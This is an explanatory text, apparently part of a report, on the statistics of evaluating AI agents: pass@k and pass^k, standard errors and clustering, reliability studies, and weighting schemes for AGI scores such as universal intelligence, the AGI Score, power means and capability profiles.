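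A model set to always choose the most likely token can still answer the same request differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes that order. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

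A small early difference can change the rest of an agent's attempt, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated attempts at the same programming tasks. The attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Repeating the test on one setup would not reveal that difference.

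An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent, whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run and had mixed results on the other 16.

### At least one success, or success every time

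Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers have used it for code-writing models since 2021. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate.

Suppose a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Unbiased estimates, meaning estimates that are right on average, are:

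pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Systems A and B, the two invented systems that each succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, show how the formulas work. B succeeded in three of its five attempts at Task 1. Those five attempts form ten pairs. Both attempts succeeded in three pairs and both failed in one, so B's pass^2 on this task is 0.3 and its pass@2 is 0.9.

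| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, successes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 55% |
| System A, pass@2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| System A, pass^2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System B, successes | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 55% |
| System B, pass@2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| System B, pass^2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

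B scores much higher than A on pass@2 but only half as high on pass^2. Squaring each task's success rate would give B a pass^2 of 0.31, which is too high because it includes pairs that match an attempt with itself.

pass@k suits users who can check the results and discard the failures, and pass^k suits those who need unsupervised work. pass@k also suits tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker may need only one success. Anthropic uses it to find faulty tasks as well: if a leading model fails a task a hundred times out of a hundred, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

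pass^k matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. A customer who has received the wrong refund gains nothing from the agent's ability to get it right on another try. Some evaluators ask for a higher average success rate instead, as METR does when it reports time horizons at 80% success.

Grading errors accumulate in both measures. If a grader's errors are independent and it wrongly accepts 10% of failures, a system that always fails a task has a 65% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the same grader wrongly rejects 5% of successes, a system that always succeeds has a 66% chance of appearing to succeed in all eight of its attempts.

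### The standard error of a score

A standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from the value that unlimited testing would give. Evaluators usually turn it into a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. For N independent pass/fail results with an average of p, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.55 and N = 20, this gives 0.11 for both A and B. But the 20 attempts aren't independent. Once A has passed Task 1 four times, a fifth pass adds almost no information about how A would do on other tasks.

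Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. On this view, the evaluator should first average the attempts at each task and then calculate the standard error from those task averages. With n tasks, task averages sᵢ and an overall average s, it is:

√(Σ(sᵢ − s)² / (n(n − 1)))

This is a simple kind of clustering, in which the attempts at each task form a cluster. A's task averages are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, so its standard error is √(0.83/12), or 0.26. B's are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so its standard error is √(0.03/12), or 0.05. A's results depend heavily on which tasks are in the test, so its score is a much less reliable estimate of how it would perform on other tasks.

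B's standard error of 0.05 is too small, though. Even if B had the same chance of success on every task, luck alone would give its score a standard error of about 0.11. The four task averages happened to be unusually close together, and four are too few to estimate the spread.

If the evaluator only wants to know how much the score on these four tasks would change in a rerun, only the variation between attempts counts. The standard errors are then about 0.05 for A and 0.12 for B. A's score should hardly change, because only one of its tasks had mixed results. A report should therefore state which kind of uncertainty its error bars describe.

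Questions can also form clusters. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### More attempts or more tasks

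Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from chance within each task. With n tasks and K attempts at each:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Extra attempts reduce only the second part of the variance, whereas extra tasks reduce both. Suppose a system's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Going from one attempt per task to two cuts the variance by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half. No number of extra attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

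Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on the 500 real problems in SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. With their own simple harness, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.1 points. The full standard error of one such run, which includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, is about 2.2 points. Random variation between attempts at the same tasks therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

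Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time may always get it right at temperature 0, and one that is correct 40% of the time may always get it wrong. This moves the variation from within tasks to between them, where repeated attempts can't remove it. A lower temperature can also reduce the score. With the simple harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, where its runs still differed.

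### Comparing two systems

When two systems take the same test, the evaluator should compare them task by task, which Miller calls a paired comparison. The evaluator subtracts one system's average score on each task from the other's and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the same tasks are hard for both systems, the subtraction cancels out that shared difficulty.

The differences between A and B are 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, which average zero with a standard error of 0.23. Combining the two systems' separate standard errors as if they had taken different tests gives 0.27. Pairing reduces the standard error only a little here because A and B succeed on rather different tasks. The reduction is larger for systems that succeed on similar tasks. If two systems' task averages have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the part of the variance that comes from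 the choice of tasks.

Evaluators can use the same method to check in advance whether a test is large enough. In Miller's example, an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, and the two systems have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, but an arithmetic slip makes the variance of the differences 1/9 instead of 1/12. With the correct variance, about 727 questions are enough. Many agent tests have far fewer tasks than that.

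Under Miller's assumptions, if two systems each made one pass/fail attempt at each of ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about nine points. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness could then be due to chance. The game scores aren't pass/fail, so the real standard error may be smaller. ARC Prize could calculate it from the two models' scores on each game.

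Repeated runs are the right method when the evaluator wants to know only whether a change helped on one fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

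A leaderboard involves many comparisons at once. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is quite likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 questions. He concludes that claims about which model beats which need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

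Paired tests can also detect changes on individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies them to repeated attempts at each task, because an average score, or even pass^k, can stay the same while an agent gets better at some tasks and worse at others.

### Error bars with few tasks

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few tasks, it can give absurd results. For A, the upper end of the interval is 55% plus 1.96 standard errors, or 107%. If a system passes all 20 tasks in a test, its standard error is zero, as if its success on future tasks were certain.

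Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often such intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Clustered standard errors also failed on small tests. Miller had recommended both methods, but the argument for using the central limit theorem assumed a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands.

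For independent pass/fail results, they recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and always stays between 0% and 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats every success rate as equally likely before updating on the results is almost the same.

The Wilson interval doesn't help with repeated attempts because it treats them all as independent. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that allowed each cluster its own success rate gave reliable intervals for clustered results. Some statisticians object that the model's starting assumption is arbitrary, but when Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where it was wrong, their intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. With four tasks, any reliable interval will be very wide, and an evaluator who needs a narrower one has to find more tasks.

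### How reliable agents have been

The first pass^k results showed a large gap between average and consistent success. On the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts, but its pass^8 was 25%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) repeats the 25% figure as "pass@8", which must be a misprint, because pass@8 can't be lower than the average success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar gaps over five attempts.

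| System and test | Average | At least one success | Success every time | Success every time if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *τ-bench* retail, 8 attempts | 61% | – | 25% | 1.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified, 5 attempts | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified, 5 attempts | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The last column raises the average to the power of eight or five. The measured figures are far higher than these, so the agents are less erratic than one might expect from their averages. Like system A, they complete a core of tasks almost every time.

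*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reliability has improved as fast as average success. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five attempts per task. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling problems from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

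They averaged three measures into a reliability score: consistency between attempts, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. They scored safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. For a task with success rate p, their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On this measure, system A would score 0.84 and system B 0.04.

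They concluded that 24 months of progress had brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA. Agents handled technical faults well, but rewording the instructions still caused failures in many models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The detailed scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* make the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability look somewhat smaller. The least accurate agent scored 16.7% on accuracy and 0.69 on reliability, while the most accurate scored 80.0% but only 0.85 on reliability. Most robustness scores were already close to 1, however, so the reliability score had less room to rise. The most accurate agent's failure rate was about three quarters lower than the least accurate agent's, and its shortfall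 from perfect reliability was about half as large. The four most accurate agents also had the most consistent outcomes, at 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on consistency, mainly because it failed consistently.

In a blog post about the preprint, also called *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, the team reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. But the formula had mistakenly given zero to every task on which the five attempts did not all agree. The preprint's harness had also allowed agents to find the GAIA answers, for example in a file that contained them. The team fixed both problems, and its main conclusion stayed the same.

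The study covers only two tests, with one harness for each, and its newest models date from mid-2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave 13 agents, including GPT-6 Astra, three attempts at each task. On tasks where the agent should stop, Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so it got each task right either all three times or not at all. On tasks where the agent should change course, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 0.111.

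Rabanser and colleagues reject, for current systems, the common objection that reliability will improve on its own as models improve. They agree that a system that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable within about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

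Current tests are much too small to show that a system has reached such rates. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. Five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks give only 130 attempts, and they aren't independent.

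## Combining many results into one score for generality

An evaluator who wants a single score for general intelligence must decide how much each result counts. ARC Prize can reasonably give its 55 games equal weight because they are all meant to test the same kind of learning. The weights need to be justified when a test covers abilities as different as arithmetic, memory and hearing, because different weights can change both the total scores and the ranking.

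### Every environment a computer could simulate

The most general formula for such a total comes from *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter write the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a choice between two buttons. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

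An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, or 80 times as much.

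The formula gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers but continues with 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for using Occam's razor, and the weights do the same for machines. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with intricate rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

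By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very simple learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. This is because the learning program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can do so only in chess. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no general method can find K. Legg and Hutter didn't know where a human would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

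Even if someone could calculate the measure, it would mostly reflect performance in simple environments. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. The weighting is deliberate, but it gives nearly the same score to two agents that differ only in how they perform in very complex environments.

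### The choice of reference machine

A more serious objection is that K depends on the language the programs are written in, which in this theory means the choice of a reference machine, a universal computer that runs them. Environments with shorter descriptions get more weight, so a language built around lists favours environments with list-like structure, and one built around logical rules favours environments with logical rules.

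Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes every program's length by at most a constant, the length of the translator. This hardly matters for many purposes, but the intelligence measure uses program length as an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's score. For an AIXI designed for one reference machine, there is an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If scores are calculated with a different machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar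 construction, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected only minor effects among simple machines when the agents were highly capable. Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof doesn't refute that expectation, because it relies on machines they call unnatural. However, nobody has managed to define a natural machine. An evaluator could require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Whoever picks the machine therefore also picks the weights in the formula.

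### Tests built on the definition

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test generates random programs, each of which acts as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards:

AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

Each V is the total reward from one trial with one of the N programs. Every extra bit halves a program's chance of being chosen, so short programs already appear more often and the average needs no weights. The programs are written in an extended version of BF, a language with eight instructions. The test discards programs that run for too long. It runs each of the others twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

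Legg and Veness tried this on several simple learning agents. After 100,000 interactions with each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that tracks only the average reward of each action up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended on the length of the trial. Small changes to the reference machine, such as the number of symbols it used, made no qualitative difference. But they tried only one language, and called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure.

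A recent test uses a language model as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asks systems to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule can be a phrase in ordinary English, in this case "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a sequence, in bits, has two parts:

difficulty = bits needed to state the rule, given the terms shown + log₂(tokens the reference model uses to carry it out)

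A word takes few bits to encode if the reference model assigns it a high probability in that context, so a rule that relies on common knowledge can be short. On the minimal machines of earlier tests, a rule about Mediterranean countries would have been enormously long.

The small reference models can check that a rule produces the right continuation even when stronger models can't find the rule. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models, which did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty (rank correlation −0.79). The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that the research group Epoch fits to results from many benchmarks. Checkable difficulty extended about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability, so the test is far from saturated.

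This approach gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of avoiding any human reference, because which descriptions count as short depends on a language model trained on human writing. It also leaves out exploration. Legg and Veness made that criticism of an earlier test in the same series, in which the system also only continued a sequence and never had to act to find something out.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues base their AGI Score on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Researchers developed the theory over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

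| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
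| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a name or story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding false facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate the two models, and GPT-4 scored zero on both. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model that can't retain what it learns needs the context supplied again each time.

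Developers partly make up for the missing memory by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues judge only what the whole system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. The disagreement matters for agents that save what they learn in files. Such an agent could answer many of the memory questions by looking up yesterday's conversation in its notes, and a grader would have to decide whether that counts as remembering.

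The AGI Score specifies tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and graders test a model by hand with the best material available. This protects the score from contamination better than a public list of questions would, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

It may also explain why, in August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% and the zero for memory are therefore results for a 2025 model, and it would be a mistake to quote them as the state of AI at the end of 2026.

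### How much the weights matter

The theory behind the AGI Score describes which abilities people have, not how much each should count in a definition of AGI. Decades of evidence support its list of abilities but not the 10% weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about adapting the tests to machines and weighting them.

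Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights with the example of an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its speed alone would earn it nine points out of 100 towards AGI, although Reynolds doubts that anyone would call a system generally intelligent if it could not retain anything new. The weights of the smaller components raise similar doubts, since planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

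Other weights give noticeably different totals. In the table below, the second row doubles the weight of long-term memory storage to 20% and shares the rest equally among the other abilities. The third row gives 20% each to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% for memory storage | 24% | 51% |
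| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41% | 74% |

Changing the weights changes people's totals only slightly, because people who do well on one mental ability tend to do well on others. GPT-5's results range from 0% to 100% of the available points, so its total depends much more on the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

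### Means that penalise a missing ability

No set of weights fully answers Reynolds's objection, because a strong ability can make up for a weak one in any weighted average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, since people's abilities depend on one another and a complex machine is often limited by its worst part. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly use an engine as a comparison, but they still add up the points.

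Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a power mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. If all the scores are equal, every value of p gives the same result.

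The invented systems A and B illustrate the difference. A's success rates on the four tasks were 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, and B's were 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

A's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero, while B's is only slightly below its arithmetic mean because its scores are close together. If the four tasks stand for four essential abilities, the geometric mean gives the more sensible ranking, but that ranking is badly wrong for a customer who needs only the first two tasks done.

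The geometric mean also makes the total depend heavily on the least certain result. System A failed all five attempts at the fourth task, but a system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five 59% of the time. If A's true success rate on the task were 10%, its geometric mean would be 0.38 instead of 0.

Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than defending a single value. The average is the area under the curve of M_p divided by the width of the range. He applies it to the AGI Score profiles, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the published 57%.

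| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Area-under-the-curve score | 7% | 24% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was much further from AGI than 58% suggests. But its geometric mean needs an explanation, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. That makes the product of its scores zero, so the geometric mean should be zero too.

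### The effect of the floor

The 16% depends largely on the floor Fourati sets for scores. Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaces any score below one in a million with that value. He describes the floor as a small constant that could stand for the least competence a test can detect. The table below gives the geometric means of the published profiles with different floors.

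| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One in a million | 0.2% | 15% |
| One in 10,000 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1% | 9% | 39% |

A memory test would need a vast number of attempts to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from one in 10,000, so an experiment is unlikely to show which floor is right. Yet raising the floor from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds nine points to GPT-5's score. System A's geometric mean is similarly sensitive, rising from 0.02 with the smallest floor to 0.21 with a floor of 1%.

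Averaging over p doesn't remove the problem. With a floor of 1%, the area-under-the-curve scores rise from 7% to about 12% for GPT-4 and from 24% to about 36% for GPT-5. This weakens one of Fourati's arguments for the measure, that its results are close to the models' scores on hard reasoning tests. He compares GPT-5's 24% with its 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, and GPT-4's 7% with its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The 1% floor gives a worse match. A percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of AGI are also on different scales, so similar numbers are weak evidence that the two scores measure the same thing.

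A tiny floor also exaggerates the first sign of progress. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 1%, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point, but its geometric mean would jump from 15% to 39%. Fourati considers an imagined successor whose only improvement is a memory storage score of 30%, which adds three points to the average and raises the geometric mean to 54%. A developer trying to raise the geometric mean should work on the weakest ability first, as Fourati intends, but almost all of the early gain would come from lifting that ability's score above the floor.

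The combined score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for reasoning, but none for adapting to unstated rules, one of reasoning's five components. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the components, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% with the published weights, or to 5% with equal weights. He concludes that ordinary averaging inflated the score. The drop could equally show a weakness of the geometric mean, since any broad ability is likely to include a zero when divided into enough parts.

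This assumes that every ability on the list is essential. Suppose a deaf person scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on auditory processing. Their arithmetic mean would be 90%, but their geometric mean would be 0%, or 25% with Fourati's floor. Few people would say this person lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Fourati's objection is persuasive for memory and reasoning, but an evaluator who adopts his formula has to argue separately that each ability on the list is essential.

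### Profiles without a total

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 does not produce a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

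For each faculty, an evaluator would report the system's percentile among a large sample of people who did the same unpublished tasks. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. Percentiles put the faculties on a common scale. In the AGI Score, by contrast, 40% for vision and 40% for working memory may not be equally far from human performance, because they are shares of points on different tasks.

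Burnell and colleagues interpret a profile by its weakest parts. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, and they suggest the 99th percentile on all ten as a higher standard. As in the strictest version of Fourati's mean, strength in one faculty can't compensate for weakness in another, but these rules don't need a floor.

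They are also demanding. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the real share must be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as well-rounded as a typical adult. Measurement error makes the standard even harder to pass. If a system that met the standard had a 95% chance of passing the test for each faculty, and the errors were independent, it would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

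Even without an overall total, evaluators still have to aggregate results from many tasks to score each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. An evaluator could combine the task results directly or fit a statistical model to them. A single score for memory could hide that a system lacks one kind of memory, just as a total for intelligence can hide that it lacks memory.

So far the proposal is mainly a plan. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and good tests don't yet exist for every faculty. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

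Google DeepMind's earlier framework, Levels of AGI (2023), rates systems on how well they perform and how general they are, and gives each system a single label instead of a number. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI outperforms 50% of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI outperforms 90%, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. Todd reports that the 2025 update still placed AI at "emerging", one step below competent.

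A system's score depends heavily on the comparison group. Levels of AGI compares a system with people skilled at the task, which Todd finds reasonable because employers hire specialists, while the 2026 proposal uses a broad sample of adults. A system that writes software better than 99% of adults may still be worse than most professional programmers, so it could reach a very high percentile under the 2026 proposal and fall short of "competent" in Levels of AGI. The phrase "a wide range" of tasks also leaves unclear how many tasks a system can fail and still earn the label.

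### What is lost without a total

Comparing two systems' profiles doesn't always show which ranks higher. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it scores higher overall under any weights that count an ability on which it improved. Systems A and B are harder to rank, because A is better at two tasks and B at the other two. Evenly matched systems will usually have mixed results like these. If each system were equally likely to lead on each of ten abilities, independently of the others, one of them would lead on all ten in only one of 512 comparisons on average.

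The size of a change is also hard to state without weights. A profile shows that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven abilities and stayed level in three. To say whether that was half the distance to AGI or a tenth of it, someone has to decide how a gain in mathematics compares with a gain in hearing. Forecasters who want to extend a trend have to make this decision, as does a government that wants a rule to apply above some level of general ability. If they use several thresholds instead of one total, they still have to choose the thresholds.

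If the evaluator publishes no total, readers and journalists may well calculate their own, probably by simple averaging, and will seldom explain that choice. An evaluator who publishes a total alongside the full profile at least lets others challenge the weights. Fourati could calculate an alternative score for GPT-5 because Hendrycks and colleagues had published the ten results behind theirs.

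## Placing tasks and systems on one scale of difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the tasks from the results, so no weights need to be chosen by hand. A modest score on a hard test can then count as much as a high score on an easy one.

### Ability minus difficulty

The theory gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability that the system succeeds at the task is:

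P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope a sets how quickly the probability of success rises as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one point above the task's difficulty and 27% of the time when it is one point below.

The formula can be used to compare systems that took different tests, if something links the tests. In this invented example, all the tasks in a test are equally difficult and the slope is 1.

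| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| System H | 73% | not taken |
| System J | not taken | 50% |
| System K | 50% | 27% |

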